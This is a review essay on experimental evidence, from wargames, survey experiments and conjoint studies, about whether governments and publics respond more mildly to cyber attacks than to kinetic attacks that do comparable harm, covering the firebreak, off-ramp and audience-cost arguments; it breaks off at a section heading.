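# Do Cyber Attacks Provoke Escalation? The Evidence from Wargames and Survey Experiments

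## What the experiments compare and how escalation is measured

A cyber attack uses computer networks to disrupt, damage or destroy something, for instance by wiping a company's files or shutting down a power station. Cyber espionage uses much the same techniques but only steals information. A kinetic attack does harm by physical force, such as a missile, a bomb or gunfire. Since at least 2011, researchers have put officials, officers, students and ordinary citizens into imaginary crises to see whether they respond more mildly to a cyber attack than to a kinetic attack that does the same harm. In many of these studies they do. If governments behave the same way, a hacked power grid is less likely to start a shooting war, but the threat of military retaliation is also less believable and so less useful for preventing the hack.

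### Why the historical record is not enough

Most known cyber attacks have done limited damage. In July 2026 suspected Iranian hackers took a small British power plant offline for four days, with no noticeable effect on the country's electricity supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open* (Matthews, 2026) reports that an attack on hundreds of French supermarkets, which French authorities blame on Iran, caused fires and destroyed food worth tens of millions of euros. Neither attack was nearly as harmful as the kind that worries military planners, which would kill hundreds or thousands of people. When a government doesn't respond to attacks like these two, the reason may be that they were cyber attacks, or just that they did little harm.

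Real crises provide even less evidence. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises*, defines a "crisis" as a confrontation with high stakes, little time and a raised chance of war. He wrote that, by this definition, there had been no experience of cyber operations in a crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The closest case since then came in May 2025, when India and Pakistan exchanged missile and drone strikes while hackers attacked networks in both countries. An Indian state agency counted more than 1.5 million attacks on India in those weeks, 150 of them successful. Patil (2025), in RUSI's *Operation Sindoor and India-Pakistan's Escalated Rivalry in Cyberspace*, judges that the attacks had no real impact on the fighting and treats a claim that Pakistani hackers had disabled 70 percent of India's power grid as disinformation. Pytlak, in *India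 Pakistan Cyber Skirmishes and the Challenge of Attribution*, notes that Pakistani media credited the military's cyber wing with disrupting Indian power lines, but neither country has a public standard of evidence for such claims. A crisis between nuclear powers has now included cyber operations, but none clearly did enough harm to test how a government would respond.

Cyber attacks with larger effects have tended to come with armed force. *Hacking the Grid* (Zonouz 2026) describes how manipulated control systems blacked out Caracas on January 3, 2026, while American special forces seized President Nicolás Maduro, so we cannot tell how Venezuela would have responded to the blackout alone. Iranian-linked hackers wiped nearly 80,000 devices at the American medical technology company Stryker in March 2026, but the United States and Israel had already begun bombing Iran, as The Cipher Brief's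 *Iran's Digital War Machine Targeting U.S. Infrastructure* recounts. Neither Venezuela nor Iran has nuclear weapons.

Another problem is that states choose which attacks to launch. If a government shelves every operation that it expects the victim to answer with missiles, it launches only the ones it thinks are safe, and scholars have no record of the rest. A long run of mild replies may then show only that attackers are good judges of what they can get away with. Booth and Reddie (2026) argue in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred* that threats pose the same problem, because when a threatened state does nothing, outsiders often cannot know whether it had planned to act. Governments also classify most of what they do in this area, so scholars have fewer cases to study, and those cases lean toward the ones that became public.

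### Escalation, ladders and firebreaks

Most of the literature takes its definition of escalation from a RAND Corporation study, *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008). *Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers significant. A month of heavier bombing of the same targets may therefore not count, while a single shot from a new kind of weapon may. Thresholds are subjective, so the two sides can disagree about where they lie. In 1995, NATO planners in Bosnia fired cruise missiles at an air-defense site because the missiles suited the task, but Serb leaders saw the first use of these missiles in that conflict as a major escalation.

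Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, with rungs running from ordinary peacetime friction to all-out nuclear war. The American strategist Herman Kahn drew one with 44 rungs in 1965, and more than half of them involved nuclear weapons.

Some gaps between rungs are harder to cross than others. A firebreak is a threshold between kinds of weapon that states are reluctant to cross, so a conflict on one side tends to stay there. Borghard and Lonergan (2019), in *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation*, credit the term to Bernard Brodie, another strategist of the early nuclear age. The standard example is the line between conventional and nuclear weapons, which does not depend on the amount of destruction. The first firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 did more damage and killed more people than any later air raid of the war, including Hiroshima, but Morgan and colleagues point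 out that both American and Japanese leaders saw Hiroshima as the start of a new phase.

That case illustrates the means-based view, which holds that the kind of weapon affects the response even when the harm is the same or smaller. On the effects-based view, the response depends on the harm, so a death caused by malware counts the same as one caused by a missile. Governments seem to observe thresholds of both types. Schneider (2019), in *Thresholds in Cyberspace*, lists nuclear, chemical and biological weapons under means, and attacks on civilians or the invasion of a country under effects. Cyber operations with no physical effects rank low on Schneider's own escalation ladder, next to sanctions and diplomacy. Schneider marks the position of cyber operations with violent effects as uncertain, and the experiments are largely an attempt to find it.

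### Holding the harm fixed

Researchers can write scenarios for cases that history does not provide. In an invented example, a power station that serves 400,000 people stops working in January. Repairs take nine days, twenty people die in the cold, and the government has established that a neighboring state is responsible. Half the respondents read that the neighbor's malware wrecked the equipment, and the other half read that its missile did. Everyone then says whether they would support air strikes in reply. The malware version is plausible because, as Zonouz explains, malicious code can open and close circuit breakers so fast that generators overheat, while the screens in the control room show normal readings.

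A short scenario of this kind is called a vignette, and a survey that randomly assigns people different versions of it is a survey experiment. Because chance decides who reads about malware and who reads about a missile, the two groups should be similar in age, politics and temperament. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the change in wording.

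Now add two more versions in which nobody dies, and give each of the four to 500 people. These percentages are made up:

| Share supporting air strikes (invented figures) | Missile | Malware | Effect of the means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 30% | 18% | −12 points |
| Twenty people die | 58% | 43% | −15 points |
| Effect of the deaths | +28 points | +25 points | |

The treatment effect is the difference made by changing one thing while holding everything else constant. When the attack kills twenty people, replacing the missile with malware lowers support for air strikes from 58 to 43 percent, an effect of 15 percentage points. With groups of this size, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points either way, so chance is unlikely to explain it. If the effects-based view were entirely right, every figure in the right-hand column would be zero, within the margin of error.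 That isn't the case, but the deaths change opinion about twice as much as the weapon does. From this table, one paper could correctly report that cyber attacks provoke less, and another that casualties matter most. Real studies that seem to contradict each other may differ in the same way.

The level of support for force matters as well as the gap between scenarios. In the made-up example, 43 percent of people still support bombing in response to malware, so the firebreak lowers the odds of force without ruling it out. Researchers also can't control what respondents read into a scenario. Kreps and Schneider, who ran an experiment of this design on almost 1,100 Americans, acknowledge in their summary for Good Authority, a political science site, that people may react differently because it is harder to identify who carried out a cyber attack. A respondent who doubts the government's finding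 about who was responsible is no longer answering the same question as one who reads about a missile.

Some researchers use conjoint experiments, in which they vary many features of an attack at once, such as the weapon, the death toll and the attacker's identity, and estimate the effect of each.

All of these designs reduce the escalation ladder to a short list of responses, which might include a protest, sanctions, a cyber attack and an air strike. Respondents rate the options or choose among them, and the researcher ranks the options by severity and counts how many respondents favor the forceful ones. This records only what one side would do, but by the usual definition an act is escalation if either side sees it that way. A respondent may choose a cyber attack as the mild option, and the experiment would not show how the other government would interpret it.

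### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The power station vignette tests how people respond to a cyber attack. A researcher could instead start with another provocation, such as the seizure of a ship, and record whether people respond with cyber tools. Or the researcher could give a cyber weapon to only some players and see whether having it makes them bolder. Writers often treat evidence on one of these questions as evidence on the others. Fischerkeller objects to this, and to applying results from everyday rivalry to crises.

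In five of six crisis games that the US Naval War College ran between 2011 and 2016, the officials and senior leaders who played launched cyber attacks only after conventional ones, because they feared that hacking would escalate the crisis. But Kreps and Schneider, in the same Good Authority article, cite crisis wargames as evidence that American decision-makers are more likely to ignore a cyber attack than to answer it with military force. Together, these findings suggest that people worry about provoking an enemy with the sort of attack that they would themselves ignore.

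To test the effect of possessing a cyber capability, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, gave some teams a means of disabling the enemy's nuclear command system. In the more intense of their two scenarios, only teams with this capability used nuclear weapons. They could do so without any team having suffered a cyber attack.

"Cyber deterrence" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean threatening a cyber attack to prevent an attack of any kind, or threatening punishment of any kind to prevent a cyber attack. Booth and Reddie tested both. Cyber threats changed players' minds less often than nuclear threats did, but players planning a cyber attack were as easy to deter as players planning a kinetic one.

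### Surveys and wargames

A respondent in a survey experiment typically reads for a few minutes and answers alone, with no colleagues to argue with, so the setting only weakly resembles a cabinet meeting. The method is cheap, and samples of a thousand or more are common, which makes small treatment effects detectable.

In a wargame, people play the decision-makers in a simulated crisis, often in groups and for hours. Schneider and colleagues used teams of four to six players, who divided up roles such as head of state, defense minister and intelligence advisor. Over about three hours, each team worked through two scenarios, in which a nuclear-armed neighbor first takes over a disputed region and then invades. For each scenario, the team wrote a plan that chose from sixteen actions and explained its aims. Each player filled in a survey afterward. Unlike a percentage from a survey experiment,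 the written plans and players' surveys show why players made their choices as well as what they chose.

Traditional wargames are hard to compare with one another. In the Naval War College series, the adversary, the players and the intensity of the crisis changed from game to game, so no one can say which change produced which result. An experimental wargame follows the logic of a survey experiment, in that the organizers run the same game many times and vary one feature. Schneider and colleagues even left out a live opponent so that every team would face identical events. The drawback is a small sample. Their 580 players made up only 115 teams across four conditions, or about 29 teams in each if the split was even, so a gap of 13 percentage points amounts to roughly four teams.

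The format can also capture decisions that never appear in the historical record. In Tantalus, the game that Booth and Reddie describe, players choose an action, receive any threats from the other players, and may then change their choice. The researchers could therefore see which attacks players intended and then dropped, across 394 games with 1,090 players.

### Five explanations

According to Schneider's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, studies of past incidents, wargames and surveys mostly find that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises. Researchers disagree about why, and about how far the pattern would hold.

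Kreps and Schneider argue that people respond more mildly to an attack because it is a cyber attack, even when it kills as many people as a bomb would. Jensen and Valeriano, in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019), hold that cyber options help leaders step back from a crisis by letting them respond without sending in the military. *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, a multi-country experiment by Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), is the main source for the view that deaths and damage determine the response, whatever the weapon. *Responding to Uncertainty* (Hedgecock and Sukin, 2023) and *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (Sukin and Hedgecock, 2026) instead emphasize doubt about who carried out the attack and the attacker's ability to disown it. Healey and Jervis (2020) expect cyber operations to calm some crises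 and inflame others, depending on how close the two sides already are to war.

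## The view that cyber attacks are answered mildly because they are cyber

Kreps and Schneider described their results in Good Authority shortly before the first Trump administration published its Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of American nuclear policy. The review was rumored to threaten a nuclear strike in response to a major cyber attack on the country's water or energy supplies. Kreps and Schneider argued that enemies would believe such a threat only if Americans broadly supported carrying it out, and their research suggested that Americans would find such a strike excessive.

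On the firebreak view, even a cyber attack that killed thousands of people would seem a weaker reason for war than an air raid that killed as many. The nuclear threshold has the opposite effect, making a nuclear attack seem more serious than its damage alone would.

This is odd, because the cyber threshold has little to support it. Schneider lists what makes a threshold strong, including treaties with penalties, agreed definitions, long precedent and public commitments that are damaging to break. But Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) point out in *Too brutal for war* that no international law bans cyber weapons, and that it remains contested whether a cyber operation counts as an act of war. If people respect the threshold anyway, the reason may be how they perceive the attacks. The best argument for the view is that ordinary Americans in a survey and senior officials in wargames both showed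 restraint.

### When the harm is equal

Kreps and Schneider published their full study in 2019 as *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains*. They recruited almost 1,100 US citizens through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Each respondent read about a cyber attack, airstrikes or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure. The researchers also varied the consequences, with some versions describing heavy financial costs, large numbers of casualties, or radiation and fallout, and others describing something less severe. Respondents then said what kind of retaliation they would support.

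After a hypothetical cyber attack that killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes, compared with 55 percent after a conventional attack with comparable consequences and 62 percent after a nuclear attack. Making the attack cyber rather than conventional therefore lowered support for airstrikes by 13 percentage points.

Measured by support for airstrikes, the gap between cyber and conventional attacks was almost twice as wide as the gap between conventional and nuclear ones. But this measure probably understates how differently people see nuclear weapons, because someone who wants to answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear strike may not choose airstrikes at all. The result therefore doesn't show that the cyber threshold is stronger than the nuclear one.

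The 13-point figure is also imprecise. The experiment used three weapons and at least two levels of severity, which makes six or more versions of the scenario, with fewer than 200 respondents for each on average. At that size, the margin of error on the gap is about 10 points either way. The gap is probably real, but it could be as small as a few points or larger than 20.

Marks (2019) says in *Hacking back may be less risky than we thought*, a newspaper report on the published study, that many respondents would not endorse even digital retaliation for a cyber attack that did as much damage as an airstrike. Kreps and Schneider concluded from this that the United States could risk hacking its adversaries' systems to disable them and prevent further attacks. They also concluded that it could not expect to frighten adversaries out of attacking, because deterrence needs public willingness to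 escalate, which "appears lacking in the cyber domain."

A poll about a real event gives similar evidence. In 2020 the United States discovered that Russian intelligence had used flaws in software from the company SolarWinds to steal information from large companies, the Pentagon and other agencies. The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* reports that only 42 percent of 2,500 Americans preferred an offensive response, cyber or physical. Most of the others wanted sanctions. When the pollsters described an imaginary "physical, in-person attack" in which Russia's agents stole large amounts of personal data, more than two-thirds preferred an offensive response.

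That gap is about twice as large as the one Kreps and Schneider found, but the cases compared are less closely matched. SolarWinds was espionage, while the question about the imaginary theft called that theft an attack. The two thefts also differed in what the Russians took. Only 48 percent of respondents had seen "some" or "a lot" of news about the SolarWinds hack. Within that group, 39 percent supported a cyber response, against 27 percent of those who had heard less. Some of the restraint may therefore have come from people who knew little about the hack.

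### What officials did in six crisis games

In the Naval War College games, the organizers gave the same problem to 150 to 200 US government experts and senior leaders. They put the players in a crisis and let them use any instrument of national power to resolve it, from diplomacy to nuclear forces. Schneider reviewed the games in *Cyber and Crisis Escalation* (2017) and used their data for the last part of her dissertation, *The Information Revolution and International Stability* (2018).

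Schneider reports in *What War Games Tell Us About the Use of Cyber Weapons* that the American teams never chose to respond to the adversaries' large cyber attacks in any of the six games, even though some had effects in allied countries as severe as nuclear ones. One player explained that "this is cyber—it's different psychologically." The organizers had told the players who was behind each attack, so doubt about the attacker, one of the main rival explanations for restraint, can't have been the whole reason.

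The players were just as reluctant to launch cyber attacks of their own. They were more willing to put systems on nuclear alert than to launch a cyber attack or even use hacking to spread information. Some feared that cyber attacks could "lead to nuclear war."

Schneider thinks it is telling that players' restraint in responding persisted even though the adversary and the players changed from game to game and the cyber capabilities grew more complex. If the restraint had come from fear of one enemy or the caution of one group of officials, it should have disappeared in at least some of the games.

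But the games had no comparison group in which a team faced a missile attack with the same effects as the cyber attack, so the review can show that players held back, but not how much of their restraint was due to the weapon. American officials seem unlikely to have ignored a missile that did nuclear-scale damage to an ally, though that is a judgment and not a result from the games. All six games also included conventional attacks, which makes it difficult to tell what prompted any particular American strike. And because players made decisions together, the thousand or so participants produced only a handful of independent outcomes.

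One game differed, at least in its use of cyber weapons. The player leading the American team chose to escalate in order to dominate, opening with cyber attacks on domestic and military targets and following with a large conventional offensive. Schneider concluded that a leader's personality and appetite for risk matter a great deal. The same could be true of retaliation, since one leader can overrule cautious advisers.

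War on the Rocks' *Cyber Attacks on Critical Infrastructure* reports that players in another Naval War College game, in 2017, all agreed that any loss of life automatically made an attack a significant national security incident. They could not find any level of economic damage that would do so, even when an attack closed the stock markets. About 125 people took part over two days, including senior leaders from critical industries such as electricity and water, and officials from local, state and federal government. They faced attacks by a state and then by a non-state group. The state's campaign included 33 cyber attacks, with effects ranging from lost data to nuclear fallout.

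This result doesn't contradict the earlier games, because a "national security incident" is a threshold for government action, which need not mean bombing. But players asked for government help almost 50 times, and in three of those requests they wanted the military to retaliate after major attacks on the electric and nuclear sectors. Players therefore don't always respond to cyber attacks with the restraint that the earlier teams showed.

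### Delay and emotional distance

Researchers have proposed several reasons why a cyber attack might provoke a milder response, but most are still guesses. Kreps and Schneider suggest that the lack of visible violence matters. A bomb kills people at once and in plain view, whereas hackers who shut down a power grid or water supply kill people days later, through cold or disease, with no visible explosion. Schneider's list of what makes a threshold strong includes a similar distinction between an attack's direct effects and those that cascade from one system to another.

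An experiment could separate the effect of the weapon from the effect of delay. One group would read about malware that makes a chemical plant explode, killing workers on the spot, and another about a missile that cuts off a city's water, so that people die over the following week. If delay and invisibility explain the firebreak, the malware should provoke the stronger response. Kreps and Schneider's experiment varied the weapon and the severity of the harm, but it doesn't show how quickly or visibly respondents imagined people dying.

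Another proposal is that cyber attacks arouse weaker emotions. After the Naval War College games, Schneider suggested that people evolved an urge to fight or flee from physical danger, and that a new, virtual threat does not trigger it. If so, people in other countries should show the same restraint.

Her later account, in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider*, is a little different. She says many people in the early 2010s expected that doubts about who had attacked, and the speed and ease of hacking, would set off conflicts. Her players instead became anxious and held back. Her "hunch" is that reconstructing an attack creates emotional distance, because leaders have time to think while someone establishes whether a system failed by accident or sabotage. She also found that experts in cyber operations and nuclear weapons played the crises in much the same way. The cyber experts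 differed mostly in details, such as calling up the National Guard to help protect the homeland.

In the first account, a cyber attack leaves people fairly unmoved, while in the second it makes them anxious, and the anxiety slows them down. The evidence fits the first account less well. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites research in which cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism produced similar psychological responses, and says it is not particularly clear why the public supports less retaliation for cyber attacks. The second account could still be right, since two equally distressing attacks can leave people with different urges. To test it, an experiment would have to measure anger and anxiety separately and check whether they account for the difference in support for force. Schneider's hunch about reconstruction needs its own test, in which some players learn the cause of a blackout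 immediately and others learn it only after an investigation.

Kreps and Schneider raise a simpler possibility, that Americans can't yet imagine a cyber attack on the scale of September 11. When they wrote, no cyber attack was known to have directly killed anyone. Respondents who read that hackers had killed thousands may not have felt the horror that a real attack would cause. This would make the firebreak fragile, because a single attack with mass casualties could make such attacks easy to imagine. A hypothetical vignette is poorly suited to ruling this out, since respondents may be unable to picture the event it describes.

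### The word "cyber" as a shortcut

People may also react to a weapon's category without thinking much about what the weapon does. Most citizens know little about nuclear yields or malware, but they have a rough sense that nuclear weapons are monstrous and cyber weapons are clean. This shortcut would produce a firebreak even if nobody thought about how the deaths occurred.

Allison and colleagues have the best evidence that such shortcuts exist. In January 2023 they ran a conjoint experiment on 1,046 American adults, recruited online to match the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Japan was in a conflict with China and Russia over natural resources in the East China Sea, and the United States was considering a strike on a factory that made weapons for enemy warships. The researchers randomly varied four features of the strike:

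| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Owner of the factory | China or Russia |
| Weapon | Cyber, conventional, cluster, chemical, biological or nuclear |
| Chance of destroying the factory | 65 or 95 percent |
| People killed | "Some," "many" or "a massive amount" |

Each respondent saw ten pairs of strikes, rated their approval of each strike on a five-point scale, and then picked one strike from each pair. The researchers collected 20,920 ratings in all, which let them estimate how much each feature of a strike mattered.

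The number of deaths had the largest effect on respondents' choices. But with deaths and the chance of success held constant, they preferred cyber weapons most, followed by conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and, last, nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon to one that was more likely to work or would kill fewer people. When a nuclear strike had better odds of success than a non-nuclear one, they picked the non-nuclear strike 76 percent of the time.

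The advantage of cyber over conventional weapons was modest. On average, respondents neither approved nor disapproved of either, while they somewhat disapproved of nuclear strikes. The survey gave the death toll only as "many," so respondents who think of hacking as bloodless may have pictured fewer deaths from a cyber strike than from a bombing. If so, part of the preference for cyber weapons reflects the deaths people imagined, which would fit the effects-based view.

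More importantly, the experiment measured willingness to use a weapon, not the response to one. Someone might like the idea of hacking a Chinese factory because it seems clean, and still want to bomb China for hacking an American one. The result shows that Americans sort weapons by category when they choose how to attack, but not whether they do the same when they are attacked. Kreps and Schneider's 13-point gap is more direct evidence on that question.

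The officials in the Naval War College games also seem to have reacted to the category, but they put cyber weapons close to nuclear ones. Schneider suggests that this came from a false equivalence. US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces, had shaped how the United States thought about cyber operations, and officials talked about "strategic" cyber weapons as they did about nuclear ones. The public in 2023, by contrast, put cyber weapons at the harmless end of the scale. A mental shortcut can therefore make people more or less willing to use cyber weapons, depending on what they associate with them. To predict restraint, the theory also has to explain which association a given group will have, and why officials who were so afraid to use cyber weapons did so little when they were attacked with them.

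### Fear of a cyber exchange

The remaining explanation, which involves no special psychology, is that the United States has more to lose from a long exchange of cyber attacks because it depends more heavily on computer networks than its adversaries do. According to Marks, respondents in Kreps and Schneider's survey often gave this as a reason for opposing such an exchange. The explanation also fits the officials' reluctance to use cyber weapons when they had conventional superiority and could rely on sanctions or military force.

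Worry about a country's own networks better explains why people don't hack back than why they don't bomb, since a country with that worry might prefer to retaliate by other means. The argument can be extended to bombing, because an enemy that has already hacked the power grid could answer an airstrike by doing it again.

If this explanation is right, the firebreak should be weaker in countries that depend less on networks, and Americans should become more willing to retaliate as their defenses improve. After the Naval War College games, Schneider raised the related possibility that the United States can safely ignore cyber attacks because it is so strong in other ways. Studies of Americans alone can't separate either idea from a general human tendency to take cyber attacks less seriously.

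Schneider has become less worried about how victims respond and more worried about attackers. In a May 2026 Texas National Security Review interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability*, she said she had once expected uncertainty to be the main route from cyber operations to war. In her games, uncertainty about cyber attacks made players hesitate, but having cyber capabilities of their own often made them more confident. She now thinks the greater danger is a state that believes it knows exactly where its enemy's networks are vulnerable and decides to strike first.

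## The view that cyber options help leaders step back from a crisis

Jensen and Valeriano think cyber tools more often restrain leaders than embolden them, contrary to Schneider's fear. In their view, a leader under pressure to answer a provocation can respond without starting a war by hacking the other side instead of bombing it. They call this an "off-ramp." The off-ramp concerns what a provoked government does when hacking is one of its choices, while the firebreak concerns reactions to being hacked.

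Their main real-world example comes from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American drone. President Trump approved airstrikes and then called them off, and the United States hacked Iranian computer systems. In their Atlantic Council paper, Jensen and Valeriano present this as a cyber operation replacing force. But Trump said he cancelled the strikes because a general told him 150 people would die, so he might have held back even without a cyber option. Researchers need to compare people who have cyber options with people who don't, in the same crisis, to find out whether those options reduce the use of force.

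### Players who avoided cyber attacks

Jensen ran his early games with David Banks of American University, and the two described the games in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog. More than 100 military officers and students took part. In "Island Intercept," they played China or the United States in a growing dispute in the South China Sea. According to *What Do We Know about Cyber Operations During Crises?* (Fischerkeller, 2021), players chose from cards for cyber, military and diplomatic actions, and an umpire rolled a die to decide whether each action worked. Over eight games, both sides were less aggressive than the researchers had expected. Players often tried to calm the dispute and rarely used offensive cyber operations. Those playing China tended to wait, spy and lobby.

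Jensen and Banks then presented a crisis scenario to 800 people on Mechanical Turk. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose an offensive cyber operation.

A second game, "Netwar," was less peaceful. It pitted the government of a weak, corrupt state against a paramilitary group, a multinational company and a network of hackers and activists. Players running the government tended to hack their domestic opponents, and opposition groups leaked secrets to blackmail the government. In a follow-up survey, again of 800 people, authoritarian governments escalated to cyber measures in 35 percent of cases, and democracies did so in 18 percent.

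Jensen and Banks concluded that cyber operations may have a moderating influence on international crises, but their results don't support that conclusion very well. Every player had cyber options, so there was no comparison group without them. Most players also avoided using them, and cyber operations can only help leaders step back from a crisis if leaders choose them in place of force. Jensen and Banks report that players were more likely to try military, economic or diplomatic measures before escalating in cyberspace, much like the officials in the Naval War College games.

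One reason for that reluctance, according to Jensen and Banks, is that a cyber weapon may work only once. A state that has secretly broken into a rival's network can keep spying there for years. If it uses that access to cause damage, the rival can study the attack and fix the flaw that let it in. Leaders therefore have a reason to save their best tools, even in a crisis. This suggests that a cyber operation meant as a way to step back from the crisis will usually be weak.

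### The simulation in three countries

Jensen and Valeriano's 2019 study had the comparison group that the earlier work lacked. Between December 2018 and January 2019, YouGov surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel, and 2,993 of them gave usable answers. Respondents advised Green, a fictional country in a crisis with its rival, Purple. The two nuclear-armed countries had similar military strength, a territorial dispute and a history of recent crises. The researchers randomly varied whether a cyber incident had triggered the crisis and whether Green had cyber options for its response. About 750 people read each of the four resulting versions.

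Respondents first said whether Green should de-escalate, respond in proportion or escalate. These are the totals for the three countries together:

| Recommended posture | With cyber options | Without cyber options |
|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 688 (46%) | 680 (45%) |
| Respond in proportion | 651 (44%) | 663 (44%) |
| Escalate | 156 (10%) | 155 (10%) |

Having cyber options made almost no difference to how many people wanted to de-escalate. Whether the crisis began with a cyber incident also made almost no difference, with 681 people wanting to de-escalate when it did and 687 when it didn't. Jensen and Valeriano single out the Russians as an exception, because 53 percent of them favored de-escalation with cyber options and 49 percent without. But with only about 500 Russians in each group, the margin of error on that 4-point gap is about 6 points.

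The cyber options did affect which actions people chose. Respondents could pick more than one action from a list that matched their posture. Among those who wanted a proportional response, 37 percent of those without cyber options chose a show of military force, compared with 24 percent of those with them. Among the few who wanted to escalate, the corresponding shares for limited military strikes were 28 and 14 percent. The off-ramp theory predicts this kind of substitution, and these results are the best evidence for it in the 2019 study.

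However, adding options to a list tends to draw people away from all the existing ones, and respondents with cyber options chose conventional responses less often in general, including peaceful ones. The share choosing sanctions on individuals fell from 37 to 24 percent, the same drop as for a show of force. The share choosing private diplomatic warnings, one of the gentlest options, fell from 66 to 57 percent.

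It also matters what the researchers counted as a cyber option. People who wanted to de-escalate could choose among four:

- publicly calling for limits on offensive cyber operations
- warning of the risk of cyber escalation
- working with social media companies to remove propaganda
- working with industry to protect networks

None of these is a cyber attack. The list for a proportional response included some hostile acts, such as defacing websites, but only 8 percent of respondents chose that, while 56 percent chose to improve Green's cyber defenses. Improving defenses is surely less provocative than a show of force, but a result that depends heavily on such choices can't show whether hacking an enemy would calm a crisis.

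The options for people who wanted to escalate were much more dangerous. They could attack Purple's critical infrastructure, its economy or its nuclear command-and-control systems, or expose its leaders' secrets. Of the 156 people in this group, 42 chose to attack nuclear command and control, while 22 chose limited military strikes. A government that found hackers in its nuclear command system during a crisis might well conclude that a first strike was coming. Schneider and colleagues built their nuclear crisis game to study this danger. For the 42 respondents who chose it, the cyber attack may have been more escalatory than limited military strikes.

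### Satisfying voters without using force

Leaders may also use force because they have promised to. If a president threatens military action against another country and then backs down, voters may see the president as weak or unreliable. Political scientists call this domestic penalty an "audience cost." *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations* (Tomz 2007) used survey experiments to provide the first direct evidence of these costs. They appeared across a wide range of conditions, grew with the level of escalation, and were especially evident among politically active citizens, who have the most influence on policy.

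Suppose a president warns a rival not to seize an island, and the rival seizes it anyway. In an invented survey, 60 percent of people approve of the president if he never got involved, but only 45 percent approve if he made the threat and then backed down. The audience cost is the difference, 15 percentage points. Now suppose the president backs up the threat with a minor cyber attack instead of using armed force, and 57 percent approve. The cyber attack has eliminated 12 of the 15 points.

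*Cyber Conflict & Domestic Audience Costs* (Shandler, 2026) uses a survey experiment to test whether the public would be so forgiving. Participants evaluated the leadership of a president who had used either cyber or conventional force. They accepted a cyber attack as forceful enough to fulfill a threat of force, even when its effects were brief and trivial. It also satisfied their desire for military action. Shandler attributes this to the public's fascination with cyber conflict, and argues that leaders can use this fascination to escape threats they would otherwise have to carry out.

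People may judge the attacks their country launches differently from the attacks it suffers, which would reconcile this result with the firebreak experiments, in which Americans treated a cyber attack on their own country as less serious than an airstrike. A leader looking for a way out of a crisis would want voters at home to see a cyber attack as strong and its victims to see it as mild. The evidence for these two perceptions comes from separate experiments about different attacks. A better test would describe the same attack to citizens of both the attacking and the targeted country.

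To satisfy voters, the government has to announce the operation or let it leak. That makes the attack harder for the other side to ignore, since its own citizens will hear about it too. A leader who could have quietly repaired the damage may now lose public support for not retaliating.

An easy way out could also make threats less believable. Theorists use audience costs to help explain why rivals believe a threat: the leader who made it will suffer politically for backing down. If a trivial cyber attack lets the leader avoid that damage, a rival has less reason to believe the threat and may defy it. Cyber options could then make it easier for leaders to get out of a crisis but also make crises more common. Shandler's experiment supports the first effect but wasn't designed to measure the second.

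### Fischerkeller's objection

Fischerkeller argued that nothing Jensen and Valeriano had published by then showed that cyber operations calm a militarized crisis. He considered their claims extrapolations from research on other questions.

Some of their evidence was historical. With Ryan Maness, they had collected cyber incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014 and found that these incidents were not associated with escalation to crisis or war. Fischerkeller accepts that finding but says it describes everyday competition. Most disputes between states never become crises, even when they involve military threats. Another scholar found a crisis in only 23 percent of the cases in a standard collection of militarized disputes, and Fischerkeller counted none among the cyber disputes. Leaders who are short of time and expect war may react to a hack very differently from leaders who are not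 under that pressure.

The 2019 simulation did place people in a crisis, but Fischerkeller objects to the order of events. Respondents stated their posture before they saw any list of responses, so the list could not have calmed them down. The researchers had also decided in advance which responses counted as de-escalatory. When people who already wanted to de-escalate picked an option with that label, their choice showed which peaceful option they preferred, not that the option would make the crisis more peaceful.

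Whether cyber options help leaders step back from a crisis depends on the opponent, and the simulation didn't include one. Jensen and Valeriano acknowledged in a newspaper article about the Iran crisis that the other side might see such moves as aggressive. Fischerkeller says a proper test would examine whether particular responses led a crisis to cool, hold steady or escalate.

He also thinks that cyber operations could make a crisis worse. A government may launch an attack that it considers mild but the other side considers a serious escalation. States have few shared rules about acceptable hacking, so such misjudgments are likely. An attack may also do more damage than intended. Malware can spread from a military network to a civilian one, and an attack on a local power grid can cause failures across a much larger one. In ordinary times the victim might believe that the extra damage was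 an accident, but in a crisis it would probably be suspicious.

Some strategists see reversible attacks as a solution. An attacker might, for instance, lock up a port's computers and offer to unlock them once the crisis ends. Fischerkeller considers this a mistake, drawing on Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied bargaining under the threat of war. Schelling argued that in a crisis the advantage often goes to the side that leaves its opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster. A country that makes a reversible attack keeps that chance for itself, because it can still undo the attack. The opponent may see this as weak commitment and push harder. Fischerkeller thinks this would be especially likely in a crisis over Taiwan if Chinese leaders already believed that the United States was in decline.

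Shandler's later result strengthens this argument. If a cyber attack satisfies voters at home, the leader who made the threat can use one to back down, and a rival who knows this can wait for that to happen. But if both governments want to avoid war, it may not matter much which backs down first.

Fischerkeller argues convincingly that the off-ramp claim was untested, but his case that it is wrong is weaker. He cites no experiment in which an opponent treats a reversible attack as weakness. His main evidence from wargames is that Naval War College players feared launching cyber attacks, but those players did not respond to large cyber attacks by their adversaries.

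### How far the 2024 wargames answer him

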